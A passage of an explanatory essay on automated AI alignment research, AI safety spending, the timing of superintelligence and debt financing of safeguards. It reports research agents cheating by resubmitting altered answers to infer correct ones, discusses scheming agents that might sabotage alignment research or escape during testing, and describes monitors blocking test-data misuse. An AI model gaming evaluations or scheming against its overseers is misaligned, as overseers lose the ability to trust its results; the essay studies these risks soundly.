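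The result transferred poorly to a larger system. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production equipment, it improved performance by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect the problem was how they adapted the method. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. For example, they changed a single answer, resubmitted their work and used the change in score to work out the correct answer.

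A second study from Anthropic's research programme came out in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and revealing private information. For each problem:

1. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 surveyed the published research.
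2. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
3. A separate system scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard tests, and rejected methods that clearly damaged its general abilities.
4. A monitor read the code in advance and blocked methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
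5. The researchers checked the best methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

On each of the ten problems, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The leading methods also beat the original model on the unseen benchmark for every problem, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

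For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems these people worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, and the human proposals closed 20%. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human proposal, so these averages exaggerate the agents' advantage over the best person.

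The contest was also unequal, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

An agent's model use still cost only about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour, almost 38 times as much. Even if all five agents ran throughout, beating the best human proposal took at most about $130 of model use per problem, not counting the processors. For this kind of work, an m well above 10 is plausible.

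In an early test closer to practical use, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released model. This is encouraging for the hope that each AI system can help make a stronger successor safe. But the score covers only the ten chosen problems, and Sonnet 5 worked directly to improve results in the simulated conversations that the main study had used as an independent check. The unfinished model had also already had some training related to alignment.

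The August study applies to failures that people already know how to measure. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title, which replaces "reliably" with "well-characterized", describes the evidence better. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They point out that some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment slow. They worry that safety could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

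Designing the tests is still partly a human job. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory asked an AI agent to create difficult benchmarks for other research agents. Without human direction, it produced one that was too easy to reveal much, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 98 out of 100. On a different benchmark, Claude scored 83 when the agent had a one-sentence brief and 66 when the agent had detailed instructions and selected sources. On another subject, the same change in instructions lowered the score only from 91 to 84. The researchers did only one run without human direction, and they expect the pattern to change as models improve.

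In the August study, by contrast, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea didn't improve their results. For now, people seem to add more by deciding what to measure than by suggesting how to raise the score, so early money is better spent on designing benchmarks than on paying people to look for fixes by hand.

These agents are also available before any AI growth boom has made people rich. Developers can pay for these agents to fix a known failure now instead of leaving it until their descendants can afford to fix it.

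### The helper has to be trustworthy first

The hardest part of leaving safety research to AI is that people must trust the AI that does it. A research agent could sabotage the work if it were scheming, meaning that it pursued a hidden goal. If another AI checks the agent, somebody has to know that the checker is trustworthy too. At some point, people need evidence that doesn't come from the systems they are trying to judge.

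*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the usual plan for automating alignment. People first confirm that an initial agent isn't scheming. That agent helps them show that a slightly more capable one is safe, the second helps with a third, and so on up to superintelligence. If people had an independent 5% chance of approving a dangerous successor at each step, they would have about a 40% chance of approving at least one over ten steps.

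Their main concern is that the plan could fail even if every research agent were honest. Much alignment research has no clear measure of success, and people often misjudge it in systematic ways. Researchers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause a disaster, so they rely on indirect tests and judge how much those tests prove. If agents learn from human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

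Errors can also arise when people combine good studies. Suppose ten papers each suggest that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about 1 in 10 million. But if all ten relied on the same theory, and that theory had a 5% chance of being false, the chance would be at least 1 in 20. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions like this.

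Human researchers make mistakes and share assumptions too, so imperfect AI research could still be an improvement. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, partly because they won't resemble human ones and partly because there will be far more research to review. Later experiments usually expose errors in physics, but people might discover an error in alignment research only after deploying a dangerous system. These arguments concern future systems, and nobody has yet measured how often such errors would escape review.

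The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* gives the best reply in defense of deferral. It argues that people only need to build AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, which can then help them work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Building this AI should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe without its help, and may be much easier. If people could have solved the whole problem alone, they could also solve it with this help, and probably faster.

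Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do expert-level alignment research. If he is right, there would probably be a period before such a disaster when somebody had AI that could have helped prevent it, even if broad prosperity had not yet arrived.

That period might be short, and people might waste it. Carlsmith lists possible failures, including scheming, research that nobody can evaluate, too few examples of good alignment work for AI to learn from, and too little time, computing power or staff. He thinks people have a real chance of succeeding but says they would also need to restrain the development of more capable AI. A company could have an excellent automated safety researcher and still use nearly all its computers to build the next model.

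He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, including the kind of work in the Anthropic studies. Agents could do a great deal of it early and use it to develop better ways of checking the more conceptual research. So it makes sense to hand over different kinds of alignment work at different times, starting with what people can check and adding more as the checks improve.

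The value of m also varies with the kind of work. It may be close to 40 for fixing a failure that has a good benchmark. It could be below 1 for judging whether a new system is safe overall if unreliable agents produced convincing but mistaken evidence, because people might then use a system they would otherwise have held back.

People can't leave the first check on the research agents to those same agents, so s is 1 for that check. If people hand over the work before they have good reason to trust the agents, the danger from misplaced trust begins immediately, and later agents will be too late to prevent it.

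## Deciding how much to spend, and whether to slow down, before the boom

People who need protection before the boom makes them richer can spend part of today's income on safety work, or they can postpone the boom and live with today's incomes and medicine for longer. Spending and delay need separate estimates, because a country could spend heavily on safety without delaying anything, and a developer could wait a year at almost no expense to taxpayers. A government also has more control over who bears the burden of spending, since it can choose who pays its taxes but not who dies of old age during a delay.

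### A model of safety spending

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. People face a single risk of extinction at the end of a period, which lasts 10 years in the main version. Out of their income y, they choose an amount x to spend on lowering the risk R(x), so as to maximise

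u(y − x) + (1 − R(x)) × V

Here u is the wellbeing they get from what they consume, and V is the discounted value of everything that follows if they survive. The best amount satisfies

u′(y − x) = −R′(x) × V

The left side is the wellbeing people lose by spending one more dollar. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by what survival is worth. The same condition can be rearranged as

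spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is based on the roughly $10 million that US agencies use when they decide on safety rules, about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. The main version of Jones's calculation is selfish, in that it leaves out any concern for future generations. It also leaves out any increase in the value of life from an AI boom.

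In the main version of the model, η is 2 and the risk of extinction is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for 10 years. This share falls to 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away, because people have longer to pay, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one.

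Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was so low, or money reduced it so little, that even the first dollar wasn't worth spending.

### A problem with the units

These shares look much too high, because the March 2025 version of the model seems to mix up years and decades. In the model, spending 15.8% of GDP for 10 years costs about 1.6 years of income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. After discounting and 10 years of ageing, the rest of an average person's life is worth about 122 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.4 years, which is about a quarter of the cost.

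The mistake seems to arise because the formula compares a share of a decade's income with a value of life counted in years. Converted to decades, the 122 years become about 12. The table shows the recommended spending before and after this correction, with everything else as in the main version.

| Risk of extinction without any spending | Share of GDP a year, original formula | Share of GDP a year, corrected |
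|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the correction, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile above a risk of roughly 2.4%, or at a lower risk if people care about future generations. With one future generation included, the corrected spending share for a 1% risk is about 2.7%. In most of the simulated runs, the recommended spending would be zero.

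So the large shares are right only for people who think the danger is fairly high, as many experts do. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

The corrected zeros shouldn't reassure anyone much either, because they depend on a pessimistic guess about how much risk spending can remove. If it takes a year of US GDP, about $29 trillion, to halve the removable risk, then $290 billion removes only about 0.7% of it. Some real safeguards are probably far more cost-effective. If the first $290 billion removed a tenth of the removable risk, it would be worth about six times its cost, even if the total risk were 1%. The recommendation therefore depends mostly on how well the first few safeguards work, which nobody has measured.

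### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones supports the large numbers by pointing to the pandemic. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because they went out, travelled and worked less. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for a decade. That is a lot, but far less than 15.8% a year.

The comparison is suggestive at best, and Jones admits there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount. People in 2020 could also see the daily death count, and they knew that staying at home reduced infections. A government spending money on AI safety has no similar measure of whether the spending is working.

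### What governments would pay on ordinary terms

As Jones describes it, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis can justify large government spending on existential risk, even if the analysis gives no weight to future generations. This matters politically because a finance ministry can agree without accepting any unusual philosophy.

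By this reasoning, the $10 million figure makes a measure that lowers every American's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion nationwide. Spending 1% of one year's GDP, about $850 per person, breaks even if it lowers the risk by 8.5 in 100,000. This is close to the threshold of 3.3 to 5 in 100,000 in the earlier worked example, which used a different method.

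Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates of about $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. They also report that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety.

The figures for money and staff are old, and both have surely grown. But even if spending had increased a hundredfold, to $5 billion a year, it would still be less than 0.02% of US GDP, and it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to Americans by 1.5 in a million. We can therefore be much more confident that people spend too little than that any particular share of GDP is right.

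A government would do better to increase spending quickly from today's level than to spend $290 billion next year. It could begin with the safeguards that have the longest lead times and stop adding money when the next dollar no longer passes the test. There are so few experienced people to hire that a sudden increase to $290 billion would raise salaries and pay for a good deal of poor work.

Growiec and Prettner get far larger numbers by asking what people would give up in every future year. With η = 1, ρ = 3% and growth of 30% a year, they find that society would sacrifice 87.5% of its consumption each year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. People far richer than we are would bear nearly all of this cost, because consumption that grows by 30% a year makes up for such a cut in about seven years. The figure shows how valuable survival is when a boom is coming. It shouldn't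 be read as a budget for this year, since a cut that large sounds absurd on today's incomes.

### How much risk is the boom worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked whether people should use a dangerous AI. Suppose it raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption (the growth rate divided by the yearly risk), up from about 6 today.

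The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of life rises as people get richer. At η = 1, it rises so slowly that people would use the AI for 40 years, until consumption had grown 55-fold, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. At η = 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer, having accepted a 4% chance. If the risk were 2% a year, they shouldn't begin in either case, because the growth rate divided by the risk would be only 5.

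A second model in the same paper treats the danger as a one-time risk, taken when people first switch the AI on. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting for growth of 10% a year instead of 2%, assuming an annual death rate of 1% without AI.

| η | AI doesn't affect the death rate | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

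Longer lives make such a difference because they don't have diminishing returns the way extra income does. People who expect the boom to bring great medical progress can therefore accept much more danger than people who expect only higher incomes.

This effect can become very large. When Jones gives the future much more weight and assumes that AI brings limitless wealth, the acceptable risk at η = 2 rises to 91% if AI also halves the death rate, but falls to 3.1% if it doesn't. The 91% figure is so high partly because fewer deaths mean a larger population, and the calculation counts everyone's wellbeing. If the number of births stays the same and lives become twice as long, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. Someone who doesn't think a larger population is better in itself has reason to be wary of the 91% and 50% figures.

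### Why two similar models disagree

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and find that, with η = 1.5, ρ = 3% and growth of 30% a year, a planner acting for everyone would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. This is far below the 4.9% above, which is surprising because Jones assumed a higher η and slower growth, both of which should make the boom less tempting.

Most of the gap comes from how much a year of life is worth in each model. Growiec and Prettner compare consumption with a bare minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At η = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. If it were worth 6 years of consumption, as Jones assumes, the acceptable risk in their calculation would rise from 0.28% to about 16%.

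The 6 comes from how much governments value small reductions in the risk of death, and people might reasonably value everyone's survival more highly than that. But 430 is hard to defend. Anyone who cites the 0.28% to oppose a risky technology is relying on the 430, probably without knowing it.

Caring more about the future can also raise or lower the acceptable risk in their model, depending on η. At η = 1, reducing the rate of time preference, ρ, from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because wellbeing has no ceiling and patient people look forward to ever greater riches. At η = 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%, because wellbeing levels off and patient people care mainly about surviving to enjoy it.

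Both papers compare using AI with never using it. Jones notes that this leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer. Suppose the acceptable risk is 4.9%, the actual risk today is 4%, and another year of work would cut the actual risk to 2%. Today's risk is acceptable, but waiting a year might still be much better.

### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers waiting to build superintelligence from the point of view of people alive now. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them and reverse ageing.

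He first compares launching now with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now would then increase expected lifespan if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

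The 97% does not justify launching today if safety is improving. Suppose researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. When the risk is 20%, another year's work reduces it to 18% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82%, a relative improvement of 2.5%. In Bostrom's model, a person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so waiting longer no longer helps them.

The right delay therefore depends on how much is lost with each year of waiting, and people can reasonably disagree about which losses to count. The table keeps the assumption that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

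| What a year of waiting costs | Size of the loss | Launch when the risk falls to | Delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Deaths, at the world's present rate | 0.8% | 7% | 18 years |
| A year of the 30% boom, with η = 1.5 and ρ = 2% | 0.6% | 5% | 22 years |
| Extinction from other causes, at 0.1% a year | 0.1% | 1% | 37 years |

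The first two rows differ because Bostrom assumes a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which is about three times the present death rate. An average of 40 years left is realistic, but most of the deaths will come late, when today's young people are old. His assumption therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay, and does so even more if new treatments would take years to reach everyone.

These losses also add up, so someone who counts both deaths and lost growth should wait less than either row suggests. The last row is closest to the view of someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival. That view favours a much longer delay, and Bostrom leaves it for later work.

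The assumed rate of progress matters more than anything in the table. If research removed only 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting would help people with the death rate Bostrom uses only while that risk was above about 71%.

Time preference usually favours a longer wait in his model, because the centuries of extra life that a launch might bring count for less. But if life afterwards would be far better than life today, impatience favours an earlier launch. People who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth should also wait somewhat longer. (The parameter for this measures attitudes to extra years of life, so it isn't η.)

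If people expected a medical breakthrough to cut the effects of ageing by 90% within a few years, without the help of superintelligence, most of them could wait decades for a safer launch.

### Who bears the cost of a delay

An 80-year-old may not survive a 10-year delay, but most 20-year-olds will. People who are ill or very poor also have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch.

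This is a new form of the fairness version of the richer-descendants argument. People who die during a delay give up their chance of a long and wealthy life so that others can have theirs more safely. Taxing the present rich helped with the cost of safety work, but it doesn't help here because nobody can compensate a person who has died. But the same people would also die if an early launch failed, and many of them have children and grandchildren with much more to lose. Bostrom thinks concern for family might roughly cancel out, because younger people also worry about their parents.

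### When a pause would help most

Bostrom recommends slowing down only at some stages. Before anyone builds the final system, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once it exists, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to help with safety research. He expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months, good progress for about another year, and diminishing returns later.

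On these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then wait some months or a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is even worth speeding up the early stage to reach the productive stage sooner.

The plan is plausible but relies on pausing when a pause would be hardest to arrange. A company that has just built the most valuable technology in history would have to leave it largely unused while its rivals caught up. The world might also become more dangerous during the pause, if slightly weaker systems were already helping people make weapons. And if the final system could escape during testing, the transition risk would begin before launch.

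In one version of his model, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and they test it repeatedly as they improve it. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. This is better than any launch date chosen in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

### Limiting the speed instead of stopping

Economists who study irreversible harm have looked at delays that end as people learn more. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman show that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its damage is hard to undo. In their model, people learn about the danger as time passes, and the reasoning resembles that behind quasi-option value.

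In practice, they also learn by using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. In the paper, a company decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't scale it back. Going faster reveals more about the technology but may cause permanent harm, while going slower delays the benefits. The company cares too little about the harm to others, or gains more than its share if things go well, and it may know more than the regulator.

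They find that the regulator can do well with a simple cap on how far the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as new information arrives. For example, a regulator might let a developer double the number of people with access to a system every three months, and stop the next increase if serious faults appear.

The cap guarantees society a result at least as good as the regulator could achieve by controlling the technology directly with its own information. If the company learns something alarming and chooses to go slower, the result can only improve. The regulator would also still want to apply the cap later, whereas it might be tempted to abandon some other policies halfway through.

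A cap gives developers time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo say their result still holds if safety research or new laws can make a dangerous technology safe, even if doing so gets harder as the technology spreads.

The paper doesn't specify how strict the limit should be. It also assumes the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can enforce the limit, which would be difficult for work inside a laboratory. And it considers only one company, so it doesn't deal with a rival in another country that ignores the limit. Still, it answers people who think the only choices are full speed and a complete halt.

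### How a pause could go wrong

A delay can fail even if the calculation behind it is right. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to accept another one when it would help. Work may move to less careful developers or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be sudden and dangerous when development resumes.

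A badly designed pause could create its own danger of lock-in if governments kept the surveillance they had set up to catch cheats. It could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, and then the benefits of AI would never arrive.

Most of these objections are weaker against a short pause with a clear purpose. A developer that delays a launch for three months to fix a fault found in testing doesn't need worldwide enforcement, and its rivals have little time to overtake it. A 20-year ban on all advanced AI would face nearly all of the objections. It would also slow general progress, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work suggests could prolong other dangers. So the case for a delay is strongest if its supporters can say what work will happen during it and what result would end it.

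### What the laboratories offered in September 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

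Neither company promised to slow AI development unless its rivals did too. This is understandable, since a company that slows down alone may give up its lead without making the world much safer. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, so the coordination the plan requires was already in doubt.

The evaluators could still supply the test results that Bostrom's flexible launch policy needs, or help a regulator decide when to tighten the kind of cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. They would cost very little compared with a year's delay. But their value depends on what happens after a bad report, and a promise to let evaluators in doesn't oblige a company to stop when they find something dangerous.

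## Having richer descendants finance protection bought today

A government can borrow to buy a safeguard this year and leave the debt to richer descendants. The work would then happen before the danger, without making the people who do it live on less. If this is possible, it answers the fairness version of the richer-descendants argument, which objects to the poor subsidising the rich. But people in 2046 can't send money or engineers back to the present, so it isn't obvious how they could pay for anything now.

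### How present people can keep their consumption

John Broome, who proposed borrowing to pay for emissions cuts, called the idea "efficiency without sacrifice". Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, explain it with a story about two islands. Wind carries smog from Windward Island to Leeward Island. The Leeward Islanders would happily pay their neighbours to pollute less, but the wind is too strong for them to send anything back. The Windward Islanders can still cut the smog without a sacrifice, because they also float gifts downwind and can keep some of them as compensation. If they choose the amounts well, both islands are better off.

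Present people also leave gifts for later people, such as roads, factories and laboratories. They can pay for a safeguard by leaving fewer of them:

1. The government sells bonds, and some investors buy them instead of financing new buildings and machines.
2. The extra borrowing pushes up interest rates, so companies drop their least profitable projects.
3. The government spends the money on the safeguard, using workers and materials that those projects would have used.
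4. Present people consume as much as before, because the resources came out of investment.
5. Later people inherit less ordinary capital, but they also get the protection.
6. When the bonds fall due, later taxpayers pay later bondholders.

Repaying the bonds looks like the moment when descendants pay, but it only moves money between people who are alive at the time. Broome and Foley therefore say that this isn't literally borrowing from the future. What descendants as a group give up is the missing capital and the income it would have produced. (A single country can also borrow abroad, in which case its descendants really do pay foreigners, but the world as a whole can't.)

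The method works even if present people don't care about their descendants, because generations overlap. A 30-year-old can pay for a bigger pension for a 75-year-old today and collect a bigger one herself from the workers of 2066. If a boom lasts only 20 years, most of the people who will repay the debt are already alive, and much of the borrowing is against their own future income.

### The climate model behind the idea

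*Global Warming and Economic Externalities* (Rezai, Foley and Taylor, 2010) models this exchange. People divide output between consumption, ordinary investment and cutting emissions. Without a climate policy, each person ignores her small effect on the climate, so people spend nothing on cutting emissions and build too many machines that emit carbon dioxide. Consumption per person ends up almost 20% below its current level. With the best policy, people spend 1% to 2% of GDP on cutting emissions and end up consuming more than four times as much as without it.

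Rezai and colleagues argue that other economists made climate policy look like a sacrifice by comparing it with the wrong baseline. In that baseline, people can't cut emissions directly, but they already invest less because they take climate damage into account. They therefore consume more in the early decades, and climate policy seems to take this extra consumption away.

Even in this model, the best policy with η = 2 leaves people consuming slightly less in the first decade than they would without it. With η = 3, the planner gives more of the gains to early generations, and nobody loses. The size of the gains also depends on the harsh assumption that output falls to zero if carbon dioxide reaches 780 parts per million.

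### Objections to Broome's proposal

Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, argues that the proposal rests on assumptions open to challenge and could harm both present and future generations. For example, if a government borrows for protection but spends the money on something else, later people inherit less capital and no protection.

Another objection is that the standard idea of inefficiency applies only when the same people exist either way, as Arrhenius points out in *A World Climate Bank*, a reply to the proposal. A big change in policy affects who meets whom and which children are born, so the people who inherit the cleaner atmosphere may not be the ones who would have inherited the extra roads. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024*, describes a later paper that redefines efficiency to deal with this,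 though he admits that it makes the result less significant in practice. The problem is smaller for a danger that might arrive within 20 years, because most of the people who would benefit have already been born.

Broome and Foley also concede that paying polluters to stop leaves the injustice of the pollution in place, and that the best outcome would require some sacrifice from present people. They recommend debt because, after decades of failed climate negotiations, they don't think governments will accept a sacrifice.

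Broome and Foley may be wrong about the politics. The economics blog Mainly Macro (2012) suggested that vested interests guide climate policy more than a general unwillingness to pay does, because if people simply refused to make a sacrifice, no one would have much reason to spend so much money trying to discredit the evidence. Debt would do little to stop a company from lobbying against safety rules that would slow it down. Broome and Foley would compensate the owners of fossil fuel reserves, but only for what the reserves are really worth, not for a market price that assumes people will burn all of them.

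Borrowing should be easier to arrange for AI safety than for climate change. Climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, and 50 years is a long time in the bond market. Broome and Foley therefore want a new international bank, backed by carbon taxes or a share of national revenues, that could issue bonds lasting perhaps 300 years. A 20-year loan for AI safety would need no new bank, since governments already borrow for 30 years. Arrhenius doubts that even the climate plan needs one, because rich governments could do the same job and could also threaten companies with unfavourable laws.

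### What a 20-year loan would amount to

Suppose a government borrows 1% of GDP for a safeguard, at a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of 5%, and makes no payments for 20 years. The debt grows to 2.65% of today's GDP. If the economy has grown by 2% a year, the debt is then 1.8% of GDP. If the economy has grown 400-fold, as in the example of the AI boom, it is about 0.007%.

The debt is affordable even if the boom never comes, but it wouldn't stay small if the government borrowed every year. With 2% growth, a government that borrowed 1% of GDP each year for 20 years would owe about 27% of GDP at the end. The debt would also be hard for the survivors of a disaster to repay. If the economy had shrunk to a third of its present size, repaying the original loan would take 8% of GDP.

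Descendants' loss equals the 0.007% only if the missing investments would have earned 5%. In a boom, some might have earned far more. If those investments, with their returns reinvested, would have grown 400-fold like the economy, descendants would lose 1% of their GDP. That is still a minor loss for people 400 times richer than we are, but it is about 150 times as large as the debt.

### What lenders would charge if they expected a boom

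The loan looks so cheap partly because the lenders in the example don't expect a boom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that lenders who do expect one should charge much more. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so a borrower has to offer them a higher rate. Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people who expect to be dead soon have little reason to save either. This argument uses the Ramsey rule again, this time to predict the market's interest rate.

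The table shows how much difference this makes when η = 1.5 and ρ = 0. Lenders think the economy will either grow 400-fold over 20 years or grow by 2% a year, and they expect to share equally in the result. The government borrows 1% of GDP at a fixed rate. The rates in the table compound once a year, so the 57% in the last row is equivalent to the continuously compounded 45% in the earlier boom example.

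| Chance of a boom, according to lenders | Real interest rate | Debt as a share of GDP after a boom | Debt as a share of GDP without a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0.005% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 0.005% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 6.6% | 0.009% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 15.6% | 0.05% | 12% |
| 100% | 57% | 20% | 5,400% |

So the plan still works if lenders think a boom is a real possibility, as long as they aren't nearly certain of it. If they give it even odds, the debt is trivial after a boom and manageable without one. The worst outcome is borrowing when everyone is confident of a boom that then doesn't come.

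The government also needs to fix the interest rate for the whole 20 years. If it borrows one year at a time and the boom begins, it must keep renewing the loan at boom-time rates. In this model, 20 years at 57% would bring the debt to 20% of GDP even after the boom.

Rates could also rise before any breakthrough. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which wealthier households will control more of the future AI labour, so households compete to build up wealth now. Their competition drives up interest rates without changing anyone's share. If something like this happens, a government that expects to need the money should borrow early.

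### What the bond market shows so far

Real interest rates in 2026 are high by recent standards but far below boom levels. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year US real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. By August it was about 3%, according to CNA's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026). In November, investors bought 10-year inflation-protected US bonds at a real yield of 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to the German-language article *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

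At a real rate of 3%, the loan in the example would grow to only 1.8% of today's GDP, instead of 2.65%. But the level of interest rates can't show how likely lenders think a boom is. In the table, a 10% chance of a boom adds little more than half a percentage point to rates, and many other things move rates by that much, such as the heavy government borrowing, expected rate rises and large bond sales by AI companies that CNA lists. Halperin himself thinks that if markets expected 5% growth, it would be hard to detect this in interest rates, and he uses rates only to rule out the view that markets confidently expect 30% growth.

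Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, which doesn't fit the simple theory. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

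Investors may have lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or come to think an extreme outcome less likely. The gains from AI may also go mainly to wealthy people who save a lot and want safe bonds. Or investors may think that AI will improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right. A government that wants to borrow benefits only slightly, since a rate 0.1 percentage points lower reduces the repayment on a 20-year loan by about 2%.

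Long-term real interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first published their argument on a forum, so they concluded that either advanced AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. If markets are right, a government should be careful about relying on a boom to repay its debts. If markets are wrong, it can borrow cheaply because lenders don't foresee how much richer people will soon be.

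### Lenders who may not live to collect

Nobody repays a loan after human extinction, so lenders who fear it should ask for more interest. If they think there is a 1% chance of extinction each year, the 5% rate rises to about 6%, and the debt after 20 years is 3.2% of today's GDP instead of 2.65%. But there is only about an 82% chance that anyone will be alive to repay it, so the expected repayment is almost unchanged. The extra interest compensates lenders for the cases in which they get nothing, so it doesn't make the safeguard a worse purchase.

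A safeguard that works also makes lenders more likely to be repaid, including on every other long-term loan they have made. But this gives no individual lender a reason to accept a lower rate, because she benefits whether or not she lends.

### What money can't bring forward

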